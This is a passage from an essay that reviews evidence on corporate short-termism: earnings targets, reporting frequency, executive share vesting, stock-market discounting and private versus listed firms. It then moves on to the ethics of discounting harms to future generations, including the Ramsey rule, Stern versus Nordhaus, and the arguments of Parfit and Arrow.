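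The R&D cuts in Terry's data seem to be real and not just relabelled spending, since new patents over the following four years also grew much more slowly at firms that just met their forecast. Managers had reason to make the cuts, because those who just met the forecast earned 3.6% more than those who just missed it and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the firm within a year, when the average departure rate was about 12%. Their firms' shares also did 4.4% better around the announcement.

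Some evidence also supports Stein's point about prices. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, found that markups, the margin of price over cost, grew on average 0.8% more at firms that narrowly met their forecasts. This is consistent with managers raising prices to reach a target and losing customers later.

Terry cautions that these gaps are not the effect of meeting a target. A firm with strong underlying business can more easily trim its research, so strong firms will be overrepresented among those that just meet their targets. The gaps also don't show how much research the whole economy loses, because a firm that cuts R&D in one year may restore it in the next. To estimate that loss, Terry built a model of the economy and fitted it to the company data.

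In Terry's model, managers like running big research programmes and would spend more on them than is good for shareholders. A board can counter this by cutting their pay when profits fall short of the forecast. The threat reduces research on average, and it also leads managers to cut research at bad moments, when profits are near the forecast. The firm still benefits, since its value would be about 1.25% lower without the pressure. But research also benefits competitors and customers, who do not pay for it, and Terry estimates that the pressure slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by a little over 1%.

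Terry calls this short-termism, though it doesn't meet the strict definition if managers overspend on research when left alone, because the company then gains by it. It is still an externality, and part of the cost falls on later generations. If growth is lower by that amount for forty years, output ends up about 2% lower than it would have been. That loss is not catastrophic, but it can occur even if no company discounts the distant future. I would not put much weight on the exact figure, since sales growth varies less than half as much in Terry's model as in his data.

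### Reporting more often in America and Britain

If quarterly reporting is the source of the pressure, companies should invest less when they have to report more often. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2017) tested this in *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, using US companies between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange had pressed its listed companies to report quarterly since 1929, while the American Stock Exchange began to do so only in 1962.

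Companies therefore switched at different times, usually because they were required to. Kraft and colleagues compared changes in investment at companies that had just switched with changes over the same years at companies whose reporting stayed the same. Investment in fixed assets fell by between 1.5% and 1.9% of total assets relative to the comparison group, and it stayed lower for at least five years. These companies normally invested about 9% of their assets a year, as CFO reported, so the fall was between a sixth and a fifth of their usual investment.

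The fall in investment is hard to explain as managers cutting waste once shareholders could watch them more closely. Cutting waste should have made the companies more productive, but their sales growth and productivity declined. The fall also came mainly from industries in which investments take longer to show up in earnings, while spending on inventories and other short-lived assets did not fall.

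These findings fit poorly with Stein's view that managers are least likely to sacrifice plant and equipment, because investors can see it. Kraft and colleagues reply that investors may see a new factory without knowing whether it was a good idea. If it loses money for its first few quarters, frequent reports give investors more chances to conclude that it was a mistake, and a manager who expects this may never build it. That would also explain why Terry found no clear cut in capital spending around the threshold for meeting forecasts. The pressure that Kraft and colleagues describe affects whether managers start a factory, and abandoning one in the last weeks of the year does little to help them hit that year's profit target.

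From 2007 British listed companies had to publish a statement between their half-yearly reports, until the regulator dropped the requirement in November 2014. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that the rule forced to report more often with companies that had already done so voluntarily. In contrast to the earlier evidence, it found virtually no effect on investment, measured by capital spending, R&D and intangible assets, either when the rule began or when it ended. The financial crisis came soon after the rule took effect, but excluding 2008 to 2010 did not change the result.

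The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two rules required different things. American companies had to publish financial statements, while British ones had to explain material events and describe their financial position in general terms, without having to give a profit figure. Of the British companies that the rule newly obliged to report, 94% gave no quarterly sales and earnings, according to a paper that Kraft and colleagues cite. Among those that had already reported voluntarily, the share publishing quarterly sales and earnings fell from 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010. In Stein's model investors react to earnings figures, and the British rule produced very few new ones.

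Nallareddy and colleagues also looked separately at companies that did disclose figures and found no fall in investment there either, which weakens this explanation. But these companies were few and had chosen to publish, so they may have been the ones with the least to fear from doing so.

The period may matter too. An American company that moved to quarterly reports in the 1960s gave investors a lot of information they could not get elsewhere. By 2007 British companies were already issuing trading statements when something important happened, and investors could also follow the companies through analysts. The share of British companies that forecast their annual sales or earnings rose from 28% in 2005 to 50% in 2010, and a company that publishes a forecast has set itself a target whatever the reporting rules. So the British result shows that a brief written update does little harm, but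 not that quarterly profit figures are harmless.

*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*, a laboratory experiment published in *Management Science*, varied how often participants acting as managers had to report. Frequent reporting made them modestly more short-termist and did not correct the overinvestment that appeared when reports were rare. This is evidence against the argument that frequent reports are worthwhile because they discipline managers, although participants in an experiment do not risk their careers.

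### Optional half-yearly reports

In the United States, the SEC was considering a move to half-yearly reports in 2019, and in May 2026 it proposed letting listed companies choose them. An AI developer that went public would also have this option. Supporters want to cut the cost of reporting and reduce some of the pressure on managers. Paul Polman, who ended quarterly reports at Unilever in 2009 when he was chief executive, claimed that the company made better decisions afterwards and no longer discussed postponing a product launch by a month or two to improve a quarter's results.

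The American evidence from 1950 to 1970 gives this argument some support, but it concerns changes to mandatory reporting, and making less frequent reporting optional is a weaker change. When Britain dropped its quarterly reporting rule, only 9% of the companies that Nallareddy and colleagues followed had stopped reporting by October 2016. Those that stopped tended to lose analysts. A company may well want to report less often but decide against it for fear that investors will suspect it is hiding something. Kraft and colleagues cite a theoretical paper in which managers promise to disclose less to protect long-term projects, but nobody believes them, so they disclose anyway and invest too little.

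Under half-yearly reporting, a company could still miss a forecast twice a year. Graham and colleagues found that managers care most about two benchmarks: the profit of the same quarter a year earlier and the analysts' consensus. Half-yearly reporting would change the dates of these comparisons but would not end them. Companies could also continue to issue their own forecasts. Several of the finance chiefs Graham and colleagues interviewed disliked giving forecasts but continued to do so as a necessary evil.

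Opponents of less frequent reporting can also argue that it would leave investors less informed. In American data from the same era as Kraft and colleagues' sample, other researchers found that more frequent reporting lowered the cost of capital by more than 0.6 of a percentage point, presumably because investors felt better informed. If firms used their cost of capital as a discount rate, a fall from 8.4% to 7.8% would raise the present value of an outcome forty years away by about a quarter. Less frequent reporting could therefore lead companies to give the distant future less weight. But hurdle rates hardly follow the cost of capital over several years, so the effect would probably be small in practice. I think the proposal should be judged mainly on reporting costs and how useful the figures are to investors. I would be surprised if it did much for long-term investment, and more surprised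 if it did anything for people in the second half of the century.

### When shares vest

Stein does not explain why managers sell shares in a given year. One common reason is that the shares have just become theirs. Companies usually pay senior executives partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. These awards vest, or become the executive's to keep, over time. An executive who receives 40,000 shares that vest equally over four years can sell 10,000 after each year. If she leaves early, she normally forfeits any shares that have not vested.

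Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2014), in *Duration of Executive Compensation*, calculated the average vesting period of US executives' total pay, weighting each component by value and counting salary and bonus as immediate. Share awards commonly vest over three to five years, but the average for total pay was only about 1.2 years, or 1.4 years for chief executives.

Comparing companies with long and short vesting periods cannot show whether executives respond to vesting dates, because a board may choose short periods for a business with few long-term projects. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2017) addressed this problem in *Equity Vesting and Investment* by using the fact that shares vesting in a given quarter come from awards made years earlier, when the board could hardly have known what opportunities the company would have in that quarter. They found that R&D and capital spending grew more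 slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's equity was due to vest. In the same quarters, companies gave investors more positive earnings guidance and analysts raised their forecasts. The slower growth in spending could mean that the chief executive was cutting waste, but it is less clear why she would find more waste to cut in quarters when she can sell shares.

Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied US companies that let executives' stock options vest early in the mid-2000s. A new accounting rule, FAS 123-R, was about to make companies count the cost of unvested options against their profits, and hundreds of them avoided this by letting the options vest immediately. Their executives could then sell years earlier than planned, for reasons unrelated to the company's projects. The rule's start date depended on when a company's financial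 year ended, so it was close to random. Chief executives whose options vested early cut investment, reported higher short-term earnings and then sold more shares.

*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) examines attempts to delay executives' paydays through shareholder proposals at US companies to tie executive pay to long-term results. Companies where such a proposal narrowly passed are probably much like those where it narrowly failed, so later differences between them are likely to come from the vote. The companies where it narrowly passed went on to have a higher market value and better operating results. They also invested more in innovation and in relations with stakeholders, the people and groups that a company's decisions affect.

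The three studies use different designs and point the same way, so the effect is hard to dismiss, but its size is less certain. Flammer and Bansal studied companies whose shareholders were unhappy enough to call a vote, and delaying pay may do more there than elsewhere. Delaying paydays also does not remove them. An executive who receives an award every year, each vesting in full after five years, will eventually have one vesting every year. She has more at stake in the future than she would under a one-year scheme, but a fifth of her unvested shares still vest each year. Boards that want to remove the temptation altogether would have to make executives keep their shares until some time after they leave.

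### A harm forty years away

Reformers often propose lengthening an executive's horizon from about one year to about five. Suppose a company learns that one of its sites will leak in forty years and that it will then have to pay $10 billion. At a discount rate of 8.4%, that payment has a present value of $397 million. The company can prevent the leak by spending $300 million today, which would leave its owners $97 million better off. But the chief executive will sell her shares when they vest, long before the leak, so she cares only about the share price on that day.

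By then the company will be poorer by $300 million plus whatever that money would have earned. If investors know about the avoided leak, the share price will be higher by the present value, on that date, of what the leak would have cost. If they don't know about it, or don't believe it, the price will reflect only the money spent.

| | Shares vest after 1 year | Shares vest after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
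| Value lost by spending $300m now | $325m | $449m |
| Value gained if investors recognise the avoided harm | $430m | $594m |
| Chance of recognition at which she breaks even | 76% | 76% |

The last row is the same in both columns because the cost and the benefit grow in the same proportion over time. Waiting five years for her money therefore does not by itself give her any more reason to prevent the leak. Under either scheme, she gains by preventing it if investors recognise the avoided harm and loses if they ignore it.

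Moving her payday from year one to year five can also help. If she is paid in year one, the price of her shares will depend on accounts that include the $300 million expense. The company would probably miss its forecast, and investors might take the expense as a sign that its ordinary business was getting worse, in which case she would lose far more than $325 million. By year five, investors will have learned that the ordinary business was not getting worse, which removes the penalty that Stein's model adds to the true cost.

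The longer wait also gives the facts more time to come out. A regulator may inspect the site, or a scientist may publish a study of the soil. If such news has a 2% chance of reaching investors each year, it has about a 10% chance of reaching them within five years. Even at 10% a year, the chance within five years is only 41%, well short of the 76% she needs. The company could announce what it has done, but investors would have to believe that the leak was coming and care about a bill in year forty. Whether they would care depends on how stock markets value distant outcomes.

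Five years is also close to the longest that pay can influence an executive who is still in office. Nallareddy and colleagues cite an average tenure of 6.7 years for US chief executives, so about six of them would come and go before the site leaked. If the first paid for prevention, the benefit would go to a successor decades later.

Much of the spending that prevents distant harm is routine, such as maintenance, monitoring and the salaries of the people who notice problems. It is recorded as an operating cost, and maintenance is one of the first things that finance chiefs would cut to reach a quarterly target. An executive who is not about to sell her shares has less reason to make that cut. This is probably the main way a five-year pay horizon could help prevent a harm forty years away. It would keep some safeguards that a company had already decided to pay for, but it would not give anyone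 a reason to build new ones.

All of this assumes that the company will eventually pay for the leak. If it won't, the executive's shares would give her no reason to prevent it, even if she had to hold them for forty years.

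## Whether stock markets undervalue the distant future

If share prices reflected distant profits and losses correctly, it would matter much less that executives sell their shares within a few years. Many critics believe that investors instead discount distant profits and losses more steeply than interest rates and risk can justify. That would put pressure on every listed company, including those with patient managers, to favor the short term.

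Whether stock markets undervalue the distant future is hard to test because researchers can't directly observe the discount rate behind a share price. An investor who pays $50 for a share may expect modest profits and apply a low discount rate, or expect high profits and apply a high one. To estimate the rate, a researcher has to make an assumption about the profits the investor expected.

### Reading a discount rate out of a share price

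Haldane and Davies (2011), in *The Short Long*, a Bank of England speech, adapted a test that the economist David Miles had run on British shares from the 1980s. In the textbook view, a share is worth the dividends that investors expect over the next five years plus the price they expect at the end, all discounted at the risk-free interest rate plus a premium for the company's risk. The test adds one more term, x:

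value today of a payment in year n = payment × xⁿ ÷ (1 + r + p)ⁿ

Here r is the risk-free rate and p is the risk premium. If x is 1, investors apply the standard textbook discount. If x is 0.95, they take off a further 5% for every year they wait.

Haldane and Davies illustrate the effect with three projects that each cost $60. The values below use a discount rate of about 8.5%.

| Project | Total paid out | Value if x = 1 | Value if x = 0.95 |
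|---|---|---|---|
| $28 a year in years 6 to 10 | $140 | $73 | $49 |
| $10 a year in years 1 to 10 | $100 | $66 | $52 |
| $16 a year in years 1 to 5 | $80 | $63 | $55 |

Investors who discount correctly would approve all three projects and prefer the slowest. Investors with x at 0.95 would reject all three and dislike the slowest most.

To estimate x, Haldane and Davies used data on 624 US and British companies. They predicted each company's later dividends and share prices from what investors already knew, such as past prices, dividends and earnings. They calculated the risk premium from the company's debt and from its beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the whole market. Any remaining difference between the actual price and the discounted forecast shows up in x.

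For 1985 to 1994 they found an x of 1.001, which means no excess discounting. For 1995 to 2004 it was 0.938. They concluded that investors were marking down future cash by an extra 5% to 10% a year. If so, investors greatly underweight distant harms. If they knew that cleaning up the leaking site would cost $10 billion in year thirty, the company's market value should fall by $865 million at a discount rate of 8.5%. With x at 0.95 it would fall by $186 million, and with x at 0.90 by only $37 million.

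There are good reasons to doubt these figures. Haldane and Davies got an average x of 0.9935 when they estimated it separately for each year, which implies excess discounting of less than 1% a year. When they pooled all twenty years, they got 0.937, which is lower than the estimate for either half of the period. A pooled estimate would normally fall between the two, so the result seems to depend heavily on the method of combining the data. The evidence for a rising trend is also weak, because eight of the nine years in which x was clearly below 1 fall in a decade that included the dot-com boom and crash.

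Any error in the risk premium also distorts the estimate of x. An x of 0.937 has the same effect as discounting at 15.7% when the right rate is 8.4%. These rates match the average hurdle rate and cost of capital that managers state, but probably by luck. If investors worried about a risk that beta and debt do not capture, x would fall even though nobody had become impatient. The test covers only the next five years, so the figures for year thirty rest on the assumption that investors keep applying the same extra markdown every year.

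The size of the estimate raises a further doubt. If investors discounted at 15.7% when 8.4% was right, anyone willing to buy a share and hold it for five years would on average turn $100 into $207 instead of $150. Endowments, pension funds and wealthy families should have rushed to buy, pushing prices up. Haldane and Davies can reply that much long-term money is run by managers who are under pressure to produce short-term results. In a 2004 survey that they cite, two-thirds of the members of the British fund managers' association and a third of the members of the pension funds' association agreed that their mandates created short-termism. Such mandates may well leave some shares underpriced, but it is hard to believe that they left shares this underpriced for ten years.

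### The American trend

Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, applied a version of the same test to individual US listed companies from 1980 to 2013. They found that x fell over the period, both on average and within most companies. By their estimate, investors at the end of the period would have paid about 17% less than investors at the start for a share with the same risk and cash flows.

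Much of this trend may have nothing to do with patience. Haldane and Davies used later prices and dividends to stand in for investors' expectations, but Sampson and Shi assumed that investors expect today's price and today's dividend to continue. With the same price and dividend on both sides, the equation simplifies to

x = (1 + r + p) ÷ (1 + dividend yield)

where the dividend yield is the dividend divided by the share price. On this formula x falls whenever interest rates fall. The one-year US government rate, which Sampson and Shi use for r, was above 10% in the early 1980s and close to zero by 2013. Dividend yields also fell, which pushed x the other way, but by less. Sampson and Shi report that the trend looks much the same among companies that pay no dividends. For those companies the formula leaves only the interest rate and the risk premium to move.

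The formula also makes companies that pay high dividends look more heavily discounted almost automatically, and Sampson and Shi treat this link as evidence that their measure works. They do have other evidence. A second measure, based on analysts' earnings forecasts, also rose, though more erratically. Comparisons between companies in the same year do not depend on the interest rate, and there the measure behaves broadly as expected. Investors discounted companies more heavily when funds that trade often held many of their shares, and less heavily when the companies invested more in plant and equipment or tied the chief executive's pay to long-term results.

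Sampson and Shi do not interpret the absolute level of x, and they suggest that investors may have had good reason to become less patient as the economy became less certain. Two of their cases show how hard it is to distinguish investors' impatience from their doubts about a firm. In the early 1990s, extra research spending was associated with lighter discounting at Microsoft but heavier discounting at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. Ericsson spent 16% of its sales on research in 1992, against 7% in its industry, and spread the work over more than forty centres with nobody in overall charge. One analyst complained that the company was doing too many things. Investors may have disliked waiting for returns from Ericsson's research, or they may have thought that Microsoft would spend the money better.

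### Listed and private companies

Other researchers avoid the problem by studying what companies do instead of share prices. If the stock market makes companies short-sighted, private companies should invest more than listed ones. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014) tested this in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, using a database of anonymous accounts that accounting firms supply for their private-company clients. They paired each listed US company with a private one of similar size in the same industry and followed the pairs from 2002 to 2011.

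In an average year, the private companies increased their property, plant and equipment by 6.8% of total assets, and the listed companies by 3.7%. Private companies also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. When annual sales growth rose by ten percentage points, a private company increased its investment by about 1.2% of its assets, and a listed one by about 0.3%. This makes it less likely that private owners were wasting money on expansion, since a wasteful owner would have no particular reason to wait for better prospects.

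Asker and colleagues also have evidence that share prices cause the gap in responsiveness between listed and private companies. The gap disappeared in industries where share prices do not react to earnings news, and it was widest where they react most. Stein's model, in which managers raise current earnings at the expense of next year's, predicts this pattern. Companies that listed without raising new money also became less responsive afterwards, although only their ownership had changed.

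The main weakness is that the matched sample is mostly small companies. Very few private companies are as big as the typical listed one, so about 70% of the listed companies in the sample come from the smallest tenth of the market. Among the largest tenth, investment responded to sales growth even more strongly than it did at the private companies. The database also has no figures for research spending. Other studies have conflicting results. One found that listed natural-gas producers respond more to prices than private ones, and another found no gain in productivity at manufacturers after buyers took them private. The stock market probably does make small companies invest too little, but there is no sign of this at the largest companies, which have the most power to affect people decades from now.

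### Cancer trials and the patent clock

The clearest evidence that companies neglect slow projects comes from medicine. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, compared cancer treatments by how long it takes to prove that they work. A trial usually must run until enough patients have died to show whether the drug extends life. Patients with late-stage cancer die sooner, so their trials finish quickly, while trials of early-stage treatments or prevention can take many years. The length of a trial depends largely on the disease rather than the company's preferences.

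Using four decades of data, Budish and colleagues found that companies invested less in research for patient groups whose trials take longer. These patients often have the most years of life to gain, and the researchers judge the value of the life-years at stake to be large.

Short-termism and the patent system could both discourage companies from running long drug trials. A US patent normally lasts twenty years from the date of application, and companies usually apply before they begin trials in patients. A longer trial therefore leaves less time to sell the drug without competition.

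Suppose two drugs would each earn $1 billion a year under patent and nothing afterwards. One takes five years to test and has fifteen protected years of sales, and the other takes fifteen years to test and has five. At a discount rate of 8.4%, the quick drug is worth $5.6 billion today and the slow one $1.2 billion. If the law protected both drugs for fifteen years from the day they went on sale, the slow one would be worth $2.5 billion. The rest of the gap comes from ordinary discounting at the company's cost of capital. None of the gap comes from short-termism in the strict sense. Under the original patent terms, even a company with a discount rate of zero would value the quick drug at three times the slow one, because it has three times as many years of protected sales.

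Budish and colleagues analyse remedies that would work without making investors more patient. Regulators could accept evidence that arrives before a change in survival, governments could subsidise slow research, or lawmakers could redesign patents. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives, and that the public sector is more willing to fund long projects. The patent system would produce the same pattern among patient companies, so the cancer evidence is better support for the claim that companies neglect slow projects than for the claim that stock markets make them do so.

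### Where the damage should have appeared

Sceptics doubt that markets are badly short-sighted because US companies have not visibly declined after decades of alleged short-termism. In 1980 Robert Hayes and William Abernathy of Harvard Business School were already accusing American managers of sacrificing the future to short-term returns, and critics have repeated the charge ever since. Yet corporate profits have generally risen as a share of national income since the early 1980s, and companies' research spending rose from 1.1% of national income in 1977 to 1.7% in 2016. If listed companies had been leaving good projects behind, venture capital and private equity funds should also have done extraordinarily well by picking them up, and there is little sign that they did.

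This is strong evidence against the gloomier predictions, but weaker evidence against moderate short-termism. A company that approves only its very best projects will report a high return on capital, so high profits can hide investments it should have made. Sampson and Shi point out that research has become less productive as companies have spent more on it, perhaps because companies have moved towards small improvements to existing products. But the easy discoveries may have run out instead, and Sampson and Shi do not claim to know which explanation is right.

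High share prices are also hard for the critics to explain. A company that will pay its shareholders nothing for ten years may have a market value of $10 billion today. If investors require a return of 10% a year, they must expect it to be worth about $26 billion by then. Its entire price today depends on what happens after year ten. Ordinary companies are similar. The average dividend yield in Haldane and Davies's sample was 2.6%. If dividends grow steadily and investors require 10%, the next five years of dividends account for only about a ninth of the price.

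Critics can answer that high share prices may reflect wild optimism about profits instead of patience, and Sampson and Shi add that price-to-earnings ratios mix up growth, risk and discounting. But even an optimistic market gives companies a reason to invest in distant growth. US investment has still lagged behind market values, which Gormsen and Huber attribute mostly to the discount-rate wedge. If investors were the impatient ones, low investment should have come with low share prices. It came with high prices instead, which suggests that any problem lies mainly inside companies.

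Critics have a better case when investors cannot see what a company is doing. A start-up can attract money with a persuasive account of its prospects in fifteen years, but few investors will hear that an old chemical company has replaced its tank linings.

Share buybacks are another common complaint. A company that spends $10 billion on its own shares cannot spend that money on research. But the shareholders who sell may invest the $10 billion in younger companies with better ideas, so buybacks by older companies do not by themselves show that the market as a whole invests too little. This defence works for money that a company has no good use for. It does not cover a company that pays for the buyback by cancelling worthwhile work, such as maintenance, that the younger companies would not do in its place. Sampson and Shi cite a study of companies that bought back shares to lift their earnings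 per share and then cut jobs, equipment and research the following year.

Some sceptics would accept even a steep discount on distant money. Anti-Dismal's *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?* (2011) relays an objection to Haldane by Philip Booth of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London. Booth argues that savers may have many reasons to demand a higher return for a longer wait, and that a market works well if it passes this demand on to companies. He is right if the market's job is to reflect what savers want, but people who are not yet alive have no savings, so their preferences cannot affect the price.

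### What a patient market would still leave out

Roe says research is divided on whether stock markets are short-termist, but his main objection is that critics blame short-termism for too much. He lists six common complaints about large companies. A short horizon could explain low investment, falling research and excessive buybacks. Roe regards the other three, damage to the environment, bad treatment of employees and dangerous financial risks, mainly as externalities.

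He compares a company that burns fossil fuel with a person who drives to work. The driver contributes to a warmer climate decades from now because he gets the whole benefit of the trip and bears almost none of the damage, not because he is impatient. He would have the same incentive even if he planned his life a century ahead.

Haldane and Davies discuss remedies such as extra votes for long-term shareholders and taxes on shares held only briefly. Roe thinks such measures might harm the climate by drawing political attention away from a carbon tax.

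Haldane and Davies need not disagree, because their test concerns only payments to shareholders. An x of 1 would mean that the market priced a company's future dividends correctly. Harms that the company will have to pay for would then lower its value by more. The clean-up bill above, for example, would lower it by $865 million instead of $186 million. A harm that never reduces a dividend would still not affect the price.

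A more patient market would make some harms worse. Suppose a company saves $100 million a year by letting waste seep into an aquifer that other people drink from, and can do this for thirty years without ever having to pay for the damage. If investors discount at 15.7%, the practice adds about $630 million to the company's value. If they become more patient and discount at 8.4%, it adds about $1.1 billion, which gives them more reason to want the company to continue.

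## Discounting money and discounting people

There are several reasons to discount later money, and most of them have nothing to do with how much later people matter. This weakens premise 2, that discounting later money discounts later people, although Greenfield and Partnoy's figures seem to support it. A death this year would count for $10 million, while the same death one hundred years from now would count for about $11,500.

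### The Ramsey rule

Economists separate these reasons with a formula that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. It gives the social discount rate:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, counting things like health and leisure as well as purchases. η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much. δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which a person's wellbeing counts for less for each year it lies in the future.

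Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 2. People next year will be 2% richer, so an extra dollar will do them about 4% less good than it would people today. If a planner also discounts next year's wellbeing by 1.5% because it comes later, she will want a return of about 5.5% before she takes a dollar from people today to benefit people next year.

Those are close to the numbers the economist William Nordhaus used in 2007, when he criticised Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern wanted much deeper early cuts in emissions. Mogensen's *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* traces their disagreement mainly to the discount rate. The table applies the numbers economists usually attach to the two positions to a harm of $10 billion at today's prices.

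| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Growth of consumption (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Loss of value with wealth (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of the harm in 100 years | $2.5bn | $47m |
| Value today if δ were the only reason to discount | $9.0bn | $2.3bn |

Stern's assumptions give harm a century from now a present value more than fifty times as large as Nordhaus's do. Pure time preference accounts for a factor of four. The remaining factor of thirteen comes from differences in how rich they expected people to be by then and how much less they thought an extra dollar is worth to richer people. A low present value is therefore poor evidence that someone gives future people less weight.

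Stern's 0.1% is his allowance for the yearly risk that humanity dies out, and he rejected any further discount on people who live later. Nordhaus instead chose numbers that reproduce the returns investors earn. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, describe market prices and ethics as the two dominant starting points for a social discount rate. Market returns show what people want in exchange for waiting for their own money, which is not obviously a guide to what they owe someone living in 2126.

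### Whether a later person counts for less

Ramsey himself used no pure time preference. He thought discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible and came from a weakness of the imagination. Nordhaus attributed Stern's similar view to the British utilitarian tradition, but as Mogensen points out, philosophers who reject utilitarianism agree with Stern. John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic in the last century, found no grounds for pure time preference. Simon Caney, another critic, argues that a person's place in time doesn't make her more or less deserving, or her needs more or less pressing.

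Derek Parfit observed that if we discount deaths at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. In a 1992 essay, Cowen and Parfit ask the reader to imagine learning at twenty-one that she will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted another helping of dessert. With a pure time preference of only 1% a year, someone in Cleopatra's time would have counted a life today as about one 760-millionth of a life then.

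A person may be impatient about her own future, but that does not entitle her to discount someone else's life. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit (1983) had in mind cases such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation, where one generation uses the electricity and another is exposed to the radiation.

Most arguments for discounting appeal to something that happens to accompany the passage of time, so even this strong case against pure time preference does not settle whether to discount.

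### Richer descendants

Growing wealth is the least controversial of these. A planner who thinks an extra dollar does more good for a poor person than for a rich one should think the same when the two live at different times. If consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people a century from now will consume about seven times as much as people do today. The planner gives less weight to an extra dollar for them because they are richer, and she would do the same for an equally rich person alive today.

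This reason for discounting disappears if consumption stops growing. With η at 2 and consumption falling by 1% a year, the growth term becomes minus 2%, and a $10 billion harm in thirty years has a present value of about $18 billion. Even if average consumption grows, the people who live beside a leaking site in 2060 may be poorer than the shareholders who saved money on the lining in 2026. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the UK Treasury, recommend weighting each group's losses according to its income to account for such differences. With their preferred η of 1.25, a loss counts 2.4 times as much for someone with half the income.

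A person's wealth is also no reason to count their death for less. A rich person loses no less by dying than a poor person, and would normally pay more to avoid it. Freeman and Groom therefore recommend that analysts put a money value on health in each future year, let that value rise with income, and then discount it like any other sum of money. They regard about 2% annual growth in that value as an acceptable default for now.

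The $11,500 figure omits this step. If the value of a life rises by 2% a year, $10 million becomes $72 million in a century, and at a 7% discount rate the death still has a present value of only about $83,500. At a 2% discount rate, however, the rise and the discount cancel and the death counts for the full $10 million, so an analyst can discount money every year without giving future lives less weight.

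Some people distrust converting harms into money at all. *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* describes how economists simplify hard questions about the effects of climate change and their moral significance when they express everything as discounted consumption. The complaint is fair, but it is about pricing deaths, and it applies to deaths in the near future too.

### Uncertainty and extinction

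Parfit argued that we should discount future effects for improbability rather than for time, because distant effects are often, but not always, less certain. A waste canister that slowly rusts is more likely to leak in year eighty than in year eight. Anyone who discounts the leak by a fixed percentage each year to allow for uncertainty is in effect assuming that it becomes less likely over time.

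Uncertainty about the discount rate gives more weight to later people. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. A payment of $100 in a century is then worth either $37 or 76 cents today, which averages about $19. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $5. The single rate that gives $19 over a century is about 1.7%, while over ten years it is 2.8%. Over long periods the average depends almost entirely on the low rate, because the value at the high rate shrinks to almost nothing. This is the main argument for declining discount rates, which fall as the effects get further away. Freeman and Groom find that uncertainty about which pattern of growth Britain will follow justifies a fall of about 0.75 percentage points over a century.

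Companies usually raise the discount rate for risk, but the theory supports a lower rate for spending that prevents disasters. A pandemic programme does little good in most years and a great deal in the years when everybody is suddenly poorer, which is when help is worth most. Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5% for such projects in their first thirty years, half the rate for ordinary ones. A company that adds three percentage points to its hurdle rate because the disaster may never happen is therefore adjusting it in the wrong direction, at least if the aim is to measure what prevention is worth to society.

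The chance of extinction justifies some discounting. If humanity has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying out each year, there is about a 90% chance that people will be alive in a century to benefit from what we do now. Multiplying the benefit by 0.9 still counts those people equally with us, because it gives them full weight if they exist.

The allowance for extinction risk is hard to keep to its proper size. The UK Treasury added 1% to its discount rate for "catastrophic risk", but a 1% yearly risk of extinction would leave humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the century. Freeman and Groom found that the Treasury's 1% combined existential risk with individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unstated proportions. Of these, only extinction risk affects whether there will be people to protect. A company's risk of bankruptcy is even less relevant, because the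 town downstream may still be there after the company fails.

### Excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow offered one of the few arguments for pure time preference. He reasoned that if we give every generation equal weight and expect many future generations, a small sacrifice now can bring endless benefits, so the present generation may have to give up nearly everything.

A simple economy shows the problem. Suppose every $100 of capital yields $4 a year for ever, and that people live off this income and save a share s of it. Capital, income and consumption then all grow at s × 4% a year. The best plan is the one where the 4% return equals δ + ηg, which gives

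s = (4% − δ) ÷ (η × 4%)

With δ at zero, people should save two-thirds of their income if η is 1.5, and all of it if η is 1. Arrow concluded that morality cannot demand so much of any generation, and that people may give some priority to themselves. With δ at 1.5% and η at 1.5, they should save 42%.

The model exaggerates the sacrifice because it leaves out new technology, which makes later generations richer even if earlier ones save little. Raising η instead of δ also lowers the saving rate. With η = 3 and no pure time preference, the saving rate is a third, and the only reason to save less is that later people will be rich.

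Parfit's reply seems better still. If we believe that no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should say that. Using a discount rate implies something different, that later suffering matters less even when we could prevent it by sacrificing almost nothing. Arrow's argument also concerns how much we must do to make our descendants better off. A person may refuse to give two-thirds of her income to strangers, but that doesn't give her the right to harm them, so the argument does little to justify a company leaving poison in the ground.

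### Special ties to kin

People are entitled to care more about their own children than about strangers, and most think they should. Their grandchildren have a slightly weaker claim on them, and their great-grandchildren a weaker one still. So perhaps each generation is entitled to care less about people the further in the future they live. Stern called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ "that has some traction", and Mogensen defends a version of it that he calls discounting for kinship.

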